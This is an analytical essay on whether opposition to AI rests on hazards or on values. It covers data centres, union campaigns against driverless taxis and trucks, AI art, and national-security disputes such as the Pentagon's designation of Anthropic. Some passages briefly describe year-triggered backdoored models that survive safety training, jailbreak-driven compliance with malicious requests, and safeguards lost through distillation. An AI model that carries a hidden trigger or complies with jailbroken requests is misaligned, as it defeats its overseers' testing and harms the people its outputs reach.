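In June 2026, the UVA National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate, paid to every resident, would persuade them to support it. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only a sum above $1 million. About a fifth of the group had no opinion on the data centre. If none of those without an opinion required more than $1 million, about 28% of the actual opponents did.

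Most opponents therefore don't seem to object on absolute principle. But they are asking for much more than the likely rise in their bills. A household that paid an extra $20 a month would take over forty years to lose $10,000. The rest of the money might be for noise, a spoiled view or a lower house price, or people might have been opening a negotiation. The median rose to $50,000 among households earning over $150,000 a year, which is consistent with richer people needing more money before it makes a difference to them.

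The refusals needn't be matters of principle either, since a farmer who believes the data centre will dry up his only well might also refuse the money. Nobody in the survey was offered real money.

### Harm, cost and consent

People who oppose a data centre in a poll may object for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy: it will harm the watershed, its neighbours will pay costs that the company should pay, or the neighbours had no say in the decision.

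In early summer 2026, Nvidia, Amazon and Google set out plans to cut data centres' water use sharply, though Fortune doubted that this would be enough to win the public over. The change could also shift complaints from water to bills, because cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity. A resident who switches from one complaint to the other may therefore be responding to a real change in the project, but someone who applied the replacement test carelessly would take her new objection for an excuse.

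Oregon has gone furthest on costs. It requires sites that draw 20 megawatts or more to pay their own share, and its largest utility has raised data centres' bills by 30%, as Tom's Hardware reported. President Trump has also had technology companies, utilities and governors sign a "ratepayer protection pledge". If people oppose data centres because of unfair bills, opposition in Oregon should fall compared with neighbouring states that have no such law. But the law doesn't address the complaint, made by 59% in the Milltown survey, that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations.

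The complaint about consent may be the easiest to underestimate, because it sounds like a preliminary to the real complaint. At a meeting in Evanston, Wyoming, residents wanted to know who the tenants of a proposed data centre would be, whether officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and whether the project would receive subsidies, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Prometheus Faces Skeptical Crowd In Evanston Over Huge 1.2GW Data Center* (2026). In an oral history in The New Republic, a resident of another town recalls a mayor who said he was hearing about a project at the same time as everyone else, but public records showed that he had already been in touch with the developer. Residents learned about the huge transmission lines only later.

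Secrecy makes the other objections worse, since nobody can check a company's water figures if the company won't release them. People may also object to the secrecy itself. For example, a resident who accepts that the data centre is harmless may still resent a mayor who misled her. Heatmap's *How Virginia, Texas, and Other States Are Starting to Regulate Data Centers* describes how some states have started to write rules on non-disclosure agreements, water and grid costs.

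Disputes over data centres often end in cancellation before anyone learns which remedy would have worked. A project that meets local opposition has roughly a 50% chance of being cancelled, according to Spotlight PA. Amazon left a project in Tucson, Arizona, over concerns about its cooling, and a developer in Indiana gave up for similar reasons. Cancelling a project removes the water use, the bills, the secrecy and the AI at once, so people's relief afterwards doesn't show which of these they objected to.

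Moratoria are slightly more informative. Heavily Democratic DeKalb County, Georgia, and heavily Republican Oldham County, Kentucky, have both adopted them. A county moratorium protects the county's water and gives residents time to get answers, but it barely slows AI, because the company can build elsewhere. One reader of Masley's review guessed that most protesters would be content if the company did build elsewhere, even if the new site were bigger. This is consistent with a local objection, but someone who wants to stop AI altogether and can influence only a county board would ask for the same moratorium.

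Northern Virginia has had data centres for longer than most places, so it may be the best guide to what people want once the buildings are familiar. *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them*, by Zhang and Siddiki, reports that residents there resist new construction but also have specific wishes for how officials should regulate it. People who objected only to AI would have little reason to develop such specific wishes.

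## When drivers' unions and artists object to AI, is safety the issue?

Safety is part of the issue for drivers' unions, which usually raise it together with jobs. The evidence so far counts against their safety claims about driverless taxis, but there is very little evidence about heavy trucks. Most objections to AI art have nothing to do with safety, although people sometimes express them as concerns about energy use or cultural decline.

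### Safety and jobs in the same sentence

The Teamsters union, which represents many American truck and delivery drivers, has tried for years to keep people inside self-driving vehicles. California's legislature passed two bills that would have required a human on board self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. After the first veto, the labour leader Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher accused officials of "trading our safety and jobs for increased corporate profits" (Fortune, 2023). She estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state. The Teamsters (2024) promoted the second bill as protection for "Middle Class Jobs, Motorist Safety".

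A third bill, which passed the state Assembly in June 2025, would require a human operator in driverless vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses. Safety+Health's *California bill would require human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles* quotes union vice president Chris Griswold, who said such vehicles "are dangerous and a threat to hundreds of thousands of California workers".

The union has mixed motives and doesn't hide either of them. Its speeches can't show whether safety alone would keep it opposed.

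In August 2026, the Teamsters sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles over new rules that let companies apply to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. Teamsters California (2026) announced the suit under a headline that promised to protect the public from "driverless truck dangers" and didn't mention jobs. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reported the union's other warning, that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their work. A headline has to appeal to people who don't drive trucks, and safety matters to them because they share the road with trucks.

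Drivers elsewhere have put more emphasis on jobs and pay. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, reports that the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxi services after a meeting with labour leaders, including leaders of the App Drivers Union, which represents over 70,000 gig workers. A Harvard transport specialist pointed out that unions are a substantial voting bloc. In Washington, DC, a bill revised in November 2026 would allow driverless taxis but cap each company's fleet at 200 and give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively. Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, calls the pairing unprecedented. The right to bargain collectively is not a safety measure, and its supporters don't have to defend it as one.

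### How often driverless taxis crash

The best independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and compares them with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years.

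Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough that police would probably have recorded them. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Crashes that injured someone were 81% rarer. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was 35%, the smallest in any city except Austin, where Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers on a small sample.

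Waymo's own researchers had already reported similar results. They found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, then extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper in 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction in the 2025 paper was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

These comparisons have several weaknesses, including that researchers must decide which crashes count. The IIHS researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that only 22% would have been reportable to police (Carrier Management, 2026). Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may account for the weaker result in San Francisco. But for Waymo's true crash rate to match that of human drivers, the researchers would have had to overlook two Waymo crashes for every one they counted.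 Insurance claims, which don't depend on a police report, are also lower for Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers, and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

The driving conditions are a more serious problem. A Chinese summary of the IIHS study, 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), lists some of the differences. Waymo's cars stayed off motorways. Half of their crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of their miles were driven without passengers, so there were fewer people in the cars to be hurt. None of the four cities has a snowy winter, so the figures don't show whether the unions are right that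 the cars can't cope with severe weather, a complaint that matters more in Boston or Minneapolis than in Phoenix.

The human baseline also includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people looking at their phones. Streetsblog's headline calls the human safety bar "way too low", and the Teamsters (2025) compare automated driving with "a highly trained human operator", who may be much better than the average driver. A fair test of the union's claim would compare automated driving with professional drivers.

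Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's record with that of human drivers yet. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per hundred million miles, so at that rate there would be two or three deaths in the 200 million miles that Waymo had passed by February 2026. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that an insurers' association is still asking for data on the severity, causes and repair costs of crashes.

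These criticisms leave the size of Waymo's advantage uncertain, especially for injuries, but they don't make it likely that its taxis crash more often than ordinary drivers on the streets where they operate. They also make it unwise to apply the result to other vehicles or streets. The abstract of the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, limits the findings to the vehicles studied.

Heavy trucks are the clearest example. California had only begun to issue permits for testing autonomous ones in August 2026, and Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to get one, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). A loaded truck on a motorway takes far longer to stop than a taxi on a city street and does more damage if it crashes. The Teamsters point out that Aurora put people back in its trucks in 2025 after less than three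 weeks without them. This isn't a crash rate, but nobody has a good one for driverless trucks. Someone who cared only about the hazard should therefore be much warier of driverless trucks than of driverless taxis.

### What would a person on board do?

In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis city council proposed putting a licensed driver in every self-driving car as a "safety monitor". The monitor would have access to the steering and brakes and earn at least the minimum wage. Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban", as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*. Council members gave both safety and the loss of gig work as reasons for the proposal.

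A monitor would help with some hazards that crash rates leave out. During a power cut in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had failed. Smart Cities Dive mentions others that drove into floods, passed stopped school buses or got in the way of emergency vehicles. Someone in the driving seat could move a stranded car out of an ambulance's path in seconds. A remote operator might be able to as well, but perhaps not when the network is down.

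It is less clear that a human monitor would prevent many collisions. People get bored watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes, and they stop paying attention. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the operator at the wheel was looking at her phone. In the IIHS figures, 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened with a person supervising. That count doesn't show whether supervision prevents crashes, because calculating a crash rate also requires the number of supervised miles.

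The rule could also increase crashes if it led Waymo to raise its prices or leave, because some trips would go back to ordinary drivers, who have 4.06 crashes per million miles. If monitors prevented a quarter of Waymo's crashes, which is a generous assumption, its rate would fall from 1.28 to 0.96 per million miles. The extra crashes would cancel out that benefit once about a tenth of the miles had moved to ordinary drivers, and all of them would move if Waymo is right that the rule amounts to a ban. For taxis in mild weather, the rule therefore fits the claim about jobs better than the claim about crashes. There isn't enough data to do the same calculation for trucks.

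### Two people on a train

The same argument has gone on for longer in the American rail industry. In July 2013, a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, then spent more than a decade deciding whether to require two people on every train. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court's ruling on the FRA's decision, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), quotes the agency's views of the evidence during that period.

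| Year | What the FRA did | What it said about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Proposed a minimum of two | It had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on which crew size was safer |
| 2019 | Withdrew the proposal | Accident data did "not establish that one-person operations are less safe" |
| 2022 | Proposed a minimum again | Research raised safety concerns, and automatic braking systems couldn't do eight of a conductor's safety tasks |
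| 2024 | Issued the rule | It lacked "sufficient data to monetize those benefits", so it described them in words |

The regulator mainly changed its mind about how much proof a precaution needs. It never found the figures it lacked in 2016, and in 2024 it relied partly on the same research reports as in 2016, although in between it had decided that they weren't a sufficient basis for a rule. By 2024 it could also point out that trains had got longer and that accidents caused by human error had become over 40% more frequent in a decade, but it didn't connect those accidents to crew size.

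Both sides cited the lack of data in their arguments. The rail union SMART complained in 2019 that nobody could prove two-person crews were safer because the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, had failed to collect the data. The agency's accident form recorded how many crew members were on a train but not how many were in the controlling cab, which investigators had recommended adding in 2016. There are also few one-person trains to study, since the largest railways still run two-person crews.

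In August 2026, the court upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that requiring statistical certainty would mean waiting for enough trains to crash. Judge Branch, dissenting, objected that the regulator couldn't name one accident caused by having one person on board instead of two. In 2019 the regulator had attributed Lac-Mégantic to a failure to follow rules. Branch also criticised its cost estimate of $6.6 million over ten years, which left out the second crew member's wages on the grounds that the largest railways already pay them. But under the rule, a railway that wants to stop paying those wages loses the saving, and leaving that loss out of the estimate lowers the action threshold.

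The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* says the government issued the rule "under the guise of safety". But the rule lets a railway run a train with one person if it shows that doing so is at least as safe, and some small railways need only notify the regulator. A rule meant purely to protect jobs would be unlikely to include these exceptions. However, a large railway may find it difficult to qualify, because the regulator itself has no conclusive data on whether one-person trains are as safe.

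Legislators who require a human operator in driverless trucks could specify when the requirement ends. It might lapse, for example, once driverless trucks had covered a few hundred million miles with fewer injuries than professional drivers cause over the same distance. A union concerned only with safety could accept that condition, but one also concerned with jobs would want something more, such as pensions or retraining for the drivers, and would have a reason to ask for it openly.

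### Four objections to AI art

Suppose a publisher puts an AI-generated picture on a book cover, and an illustrator complains. She may have lost the commission, or the image generator's developer may have trained it on her drawings without asking. She may find the picture ugly. Or she may believe that a picture isn't art unless a human made it, however good it looks.

One picture can prompt all four complaints, so people easily confuse them, but they have different remedies. Other work at the same rate would make up for the artist's lost income. Being able to refuse permission or charge for it would resolve her complaint about consent. A better generator might produce a picture she likes, but no generator could satisfy her if she thinks that art needs a human maker.

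The complaints about consent, ugliness and the human maker are openly about values. The complaint about income combines a forecast that illustrators will earn less with a view about who should bear the loss. None of these complaints depends on a hazard claim.

Complaints about energy and cultural decline are different because they allege harm to everyone. The electricity used to make a picture can be measured, and someone who objects to it should be equally troubled by a computer game that uses as much. "Cultural decline" is ambiguous. It may be a forecast that fewer people will learn to draw if beginners can't find paid work, which anyone could check by counting students and first commissions. It may also mean that a culture full of machine-made pictures would be worse even if just as many people drew. That is a respectable objection based on values, and counting art students wouldn't resolve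 it.

### The same work with a different label

Researchers can separate dislike of a work from dislike of its maker by changing only the label that says whether AI or a person made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews these experiments. People like a painting less and find it less beautiful, profound and valuable when they believe AI made it than when they believe a person did. This happens even when they say they can't tell AI works from human ones. One study found a larger drop in awe and perceived creativity among people who think only humans can be creative.

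*The human-authorship halo* (2025) measured how much labels bias readers in favour of work they believe is human. Its 556 participants read passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and imitations by GPT-4. Some readers saw no labels, some saw correct ones and some saw swapped ones. The labels produced a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of supposedly human work, a fairly small effect by the usual statistical convention. Thirteen AI models that judged the same passages showed a bias of 34.3 points, perhaps because they had learned the prejudice from people.

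Chen and colleagues analysed how people judge pictures that aren't labelled as human-made or AI-generated. In late 2024, a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers to guess which ones a human had made and to choose a favourite. Over 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60%, not much better than guessing. The two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both AI-generated. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60% of those who liked it most.

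People also tended to think that work they enjoyed was made by a human. They were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. They may have assumed that a picture they liked so much must be human-made, or they may have liked it more because they already thought it was. The test can't separate these explanations because people named a favourite only after judging all the pictures. In a poetry experiment, 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. They were still more likely to guess that a poem was by a human if they had rated it higher, even though they rated the AI poems higher overall.

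Many critics, then, can't be objecting only to how the work looks. But the blogger's AI pictures came from people who make AI art and were presumably better than the average advertisement, so someone who says that most AI pictures are ugly may be right about the ones she sees.

It can also be reasonable to like a work less after learning where it came from. A man who treasures a jumper because his grandmother knitted it will feel differently if he finds a factory label inside, even though the jumper is just as warm. The label experiments don't show which value explains the lower ratings, however, because "made by AI" may remind people of unpaid artists as well as of the missing human. Researchers could add a third label saying that the picture was made by an AI trained only on work by artists who agreed and were paid. If ratings recovered, much of the objection would be about consent and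 money.

### What Hollywood bargained for

In the Hollywood strikes of 2023, writers and actors objected to AI openly as a labour issue and didn't have to argue that it would injure anyone. Screenwriters stopped work in May and actors in July, over pay as well as AI. Writers didn't want studios to replace them with software or hire them cheaply to tidy up its drafts, and actors didn't want studios to scan them once and reuse their likenesses without paying them.

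The contracts that ended the strikes addressed these complaints fairly directly. Studios need an actor's consent to make a digital replica and must pay for its use. They can't require a writer to use AI, and they can't treat a chatbot's draft as source material in order to reduce a writer's pay or credit.

The next round of bargaining ended without a strike. Writers approved a new contract in April 2026 and actors approved theirs in June (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Union leaders say the actors' deal adds protections against synthetic performers. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports a 91.42% vote in favour of the deal. The union's members also ratified new television animation contracts in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

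The unions' objection was mostly about income and consent by the compensation test, because they accepted terms on which studios may use AI. Their settlement doesn't show that every actor felt the same way. Only about 19% of eligible members voted on the June contract, and some who voted for it may have done so because the pay was good, even though they think a synthetic performer is an insult to acting.

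Actors could be frank partly because they had someone to bargain with. Rideshare drivers are usually independent contractors, who generally have no right to bargain collectively under federal law, and Waymo doesn't employ them anyway. A taxi driver who wants to influence Waymo has to go through a city council or a state regulator, where a safety argument helps. The Washington bill would let drivers bargain too, which would be a chance to see whether they then talked less about crashes.

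### The workers' reply

Critics such as the R Street Institute describe the California lawsuit as obstruction (*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it*, 2026). The unions' best reply is that people who work with a machine often notice its dangers first, and that having a stake in the outcome doesn't make their observations false.

The train hearings support this. A former locomotive engineer testified that a young child on the track once ignored his horn and bell, and that his conductor saved the child's life by running out onto the nose of the engine to wave a warning. Accident forms don't record near misses like this one. The court accepted such accounts as evidence, along with others about crew members who fell ill or ambulances stuck behind stopped trains. But the sample is lopsided, because an engineer whose conductor saved a life has more reason to write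 to the regulator than one whose conductor distracted him. First-hand accounts are therefore better evidence that a hazard exists than of how common it is.

Workers can also fairly answer that losing a job is a harm. An illustrator knows she has lost commissions long before the loss appears in statistics. The unions' figures of a quarter of a million and 400,000 lost jobs are hazard claims and deserve the same scrutiny as a crash rate, including how quickly the jobs would be lost. Goldman Sachs expects robotaxis to have about 8% of the American rideshare market by 2030, according to Rogelberg. If drivers lost work in proportion, about one job in twelve would disappear, or fewer if the market grew.

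A driver who borrowed money to buy her car still owes that money after she loses her passengers to safer driverless taxis. A city could accept every figure in the IIHS study and still decide that the taxi companies should help pay off her loan.

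## When do security warnings about AI settle who controls it?

A security warning settles who controls AI when the proposed protection lets someone decide who may use a model or what they may use it for. Even if the warning is true, acting on it can shift power from users to companies, or from companies to governments. Such warnings can also be harder to check than claims about driverless taxis, because officials who warn about national security often keep their evidence secret, while anyone can look up Waymo's crash rate.

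### Models anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain it. People who want to restrict such releases make a hazard claim about misuse. A criminal can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, nobody will monitor what he asks it, and the developer can't withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts all three points, though it credits open-weight models with large benefits for research and for people with few resources.

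Opponents of restriction respond with their own hazard claim, that if only a few companies and governments hold the best models, they can read users' requests, raise prices and cut off anyone they dislike. A clinic that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it without their permission.

Researchers can measure how much releasing a model adds to what a criminal could already do. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained one to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI was testing its own product, but anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the test.

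The added risk also depends on how developers build a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, another study from 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive retraining on that material, although it could still use dangerous information in its prompt.

These results are reassuring about 2025's open-weight models but less informative about later ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. If the lag stays under a year, people will be able to download a comparable model by the spring of 2027.

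Whether a release looks dangerous also depends on the baseline testers choose. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success using the models already available, and that each of ten new releases adds a tenth of a percentage point. If testers compare each release only with the last, the attacker's chance will double to 2% without any single release looking dangerous.

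Two people could accept all these figures and still disagree about the release. One may trust a handful of companies to screen users and want them to keep doing it, while the other may think nobody should have that power, even if that means some extra crime. Testing the model can't settle this disagreement, though the track records of the companies and governments involved are relevant evidence.

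### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreigners (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all customers.

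Officials said the hazard was a threat to national security. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access* noted at the time that they hadn't publicly explained the threat. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who aren't supposed to have them. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

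The department gained the power to decide who could use a product already on sale. Lutnick's notice said that exporting the models no longer required a licence, which implies that it had required one for nineteen days.

There is a reasonable case for the order. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a foreign intelligence service as well as the people trying to fix those flaws. If officials had learned of a specific way to misuse it, publishing the details might have helped attackers. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. This fits a fear of misuse better than a wish to keep control of the models. But an official who mainly wanted to assert authority over the industry could also have relented once the company cooperated.

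The order would have been useless against a model people had already downloaded. Security officials see this as the danger of open weights, while a foreign customer who lost Fable overnight might see it as the best reason to want them.

### A security claim and a commercial one

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted since late 2024 and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop reported that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different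 accounts and platforms. MeriTalk reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

The commercial complaint is that a rival gets valuable abilities without paying the full cost of developing them, and the security complaint is that the copy may be more dangerous than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April that distilled models can lose built-in safeguards, RTTNews reported. For example, a company that collects only a model's answers to programming questions may copy the model's programming ability without copying its refusal to write malware.

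Either complaint could be right even if the other were wrong. If a Chinese company distilled Claude and kept every safeguard, Anthropic would still have lost the benefit of its investment. If Anthropic sold the same outputs to a company that trained a model on them without the safeguards, nobody would have taken anything improperly, but the model would be just as dangerous.

Much of the public evidence that distillation happened comes from companies that compete with the accused. OpenAI and Anthropic reported large campaigns early in 2026, and Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. These companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, but they also hold the records of who sent which requests, so they are the most likely to notice distillation. An outsider would need to see those records to check their claims.

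The claim about safeguards is easier to test, because many Chinese models are open-weight. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The center belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but others can repeat its tests. The results show that the safeguards were weak, but they don't show that distillation was the cause, because a developer that trained a model entirely from scratch might also neglect safeguards.

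Kratsios argued that the abilities of the Chinese companies' models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the Chinese models keep pace after American companies have blocked most of the suspicious requests, distillation was less important than officials thought.

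The Chinese embassy denied the April accusations, calling them "pure slander", PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November Reuters report. The American agencies partly agree with that defence. They recognise distillation as legitimate and useful in research but object to the scale and methods of the alleged campaigns, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

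Following the advisory, which isn't a law, would give American companies more control over what other people may learn from their products. The agencies asked the companies to share intelligence about suspicious users and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Making the answers worse would protect both security and profits, so readers can't tell from the remedy which concern came first. It could also harm a researcher whom a company wrongly suspected, since she might never learn that she was getting worse answers than other people.

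### Claude and the Pentagon

The US military's dispute with Anthropic is much better documented, because Anthropic sued. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade them to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

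Anthropic's objections concerned both hazards and values. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, a hazard claim that might not apply to a better model. It also said that some uses of AI undermine democratic values, an objection that would be stronger if an AI system could conduct mass surveillance perfectly. Following Anthropic's warnings would also have given a private company some say over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

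On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might tamper with equipment the military relies on. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. It was the first time the government had publicly applied the label to an American company, according to CGTN (2026).

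The main evidence was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The claim about backdoors failed in court. Anthropic showed that after it delivers a model to the military, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask. The department and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the only concern specific to Anthropic was whether the department could trust the company.

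On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had wrongly denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the supposedly dangerous product. The day after the formal designation, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

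Hegseth's ultimatum supports the same conclusion. He was prepared to drop the threatened designation if Anthropic signed a contract, even though signing would not have removed the company's ability to tamper with a future version of Claude. His defenders could reply that a company's willingness to sign is evidence about whether it can be trusted.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic also challenged a second designation, made under a different law. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on September 25, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

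| | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What counts | Sabotage or other subversion | Manipulating a product so that it won't work, whatever the motive |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
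| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Both courts could be right about the definition of a supply chain risk because the laws differ, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin on the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about why officials had acted. Judges may not agree on a motive even when they can demand documents, and someone reading a press release has much less evidence.

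The majority's reasoning is also the government's best argument. A soldier whose software refuses an order is in the same danger whether its maker is malicious or principled. Anthropic can't alter a model it has already delivered, but it trains the next one, and the military can't use an old version forever. Judge Katsas, who wrote the opinion, found that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department needed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

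Anthropic's own research gives this some support. In 2024, its researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, so the military's tests might miss something similar. But that risk would apply to any supplier's model.

These arguments are good reasons for the military to buy another model, which Lin agreed it was free to do. They are much weaker reasons to remove Claude from a housing finance agency, or to bar a defence contractor from using it in unrelated work, as Hegseth's announcement did. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept whatever the Secretary demanded or risk the same label.

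Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche stated the government's position that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". He did not mention sabotage. His position is a serious value claim, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. The department could have acted on it by ending the contract. But to keep Claude out of other contractors' military work under these laws, it had to find a security risk, much as European governments once had to find a danger in GM maize.

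On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

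### Judging a claim without seeing the evidence

The six tests for disguised value objections depend on knowing what the alleged harm is. A customer who lost access to Fable in June couldn't judge whether officials would still object if the problem were fixed, because officials hadn't said what it was. Secrecy can be justified, but it also makes it easier to mistake a weak claim for a strong one.

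An outsider can still reason about how much a warning is worth. Suppose that officials consider restricting AI models on a thousand occasions, and that the danger is real on 200 of them. They issue a warning in 180 of those cases. They also issue one in 240 of the 800 cases where there is no real danger, because they are cautious or because they want the control. Only 180 of the 420 warnings, or 43%, are then well founded. Now suppose that independent reviewers see the secret evidence and uphold 162 of the well-founded warnings but only 48 of the others. A warning that passes this review has a 77% chance of being well founded. If the reviewers uphold everything, the chance stays at 43%. (All the figures are invented.)

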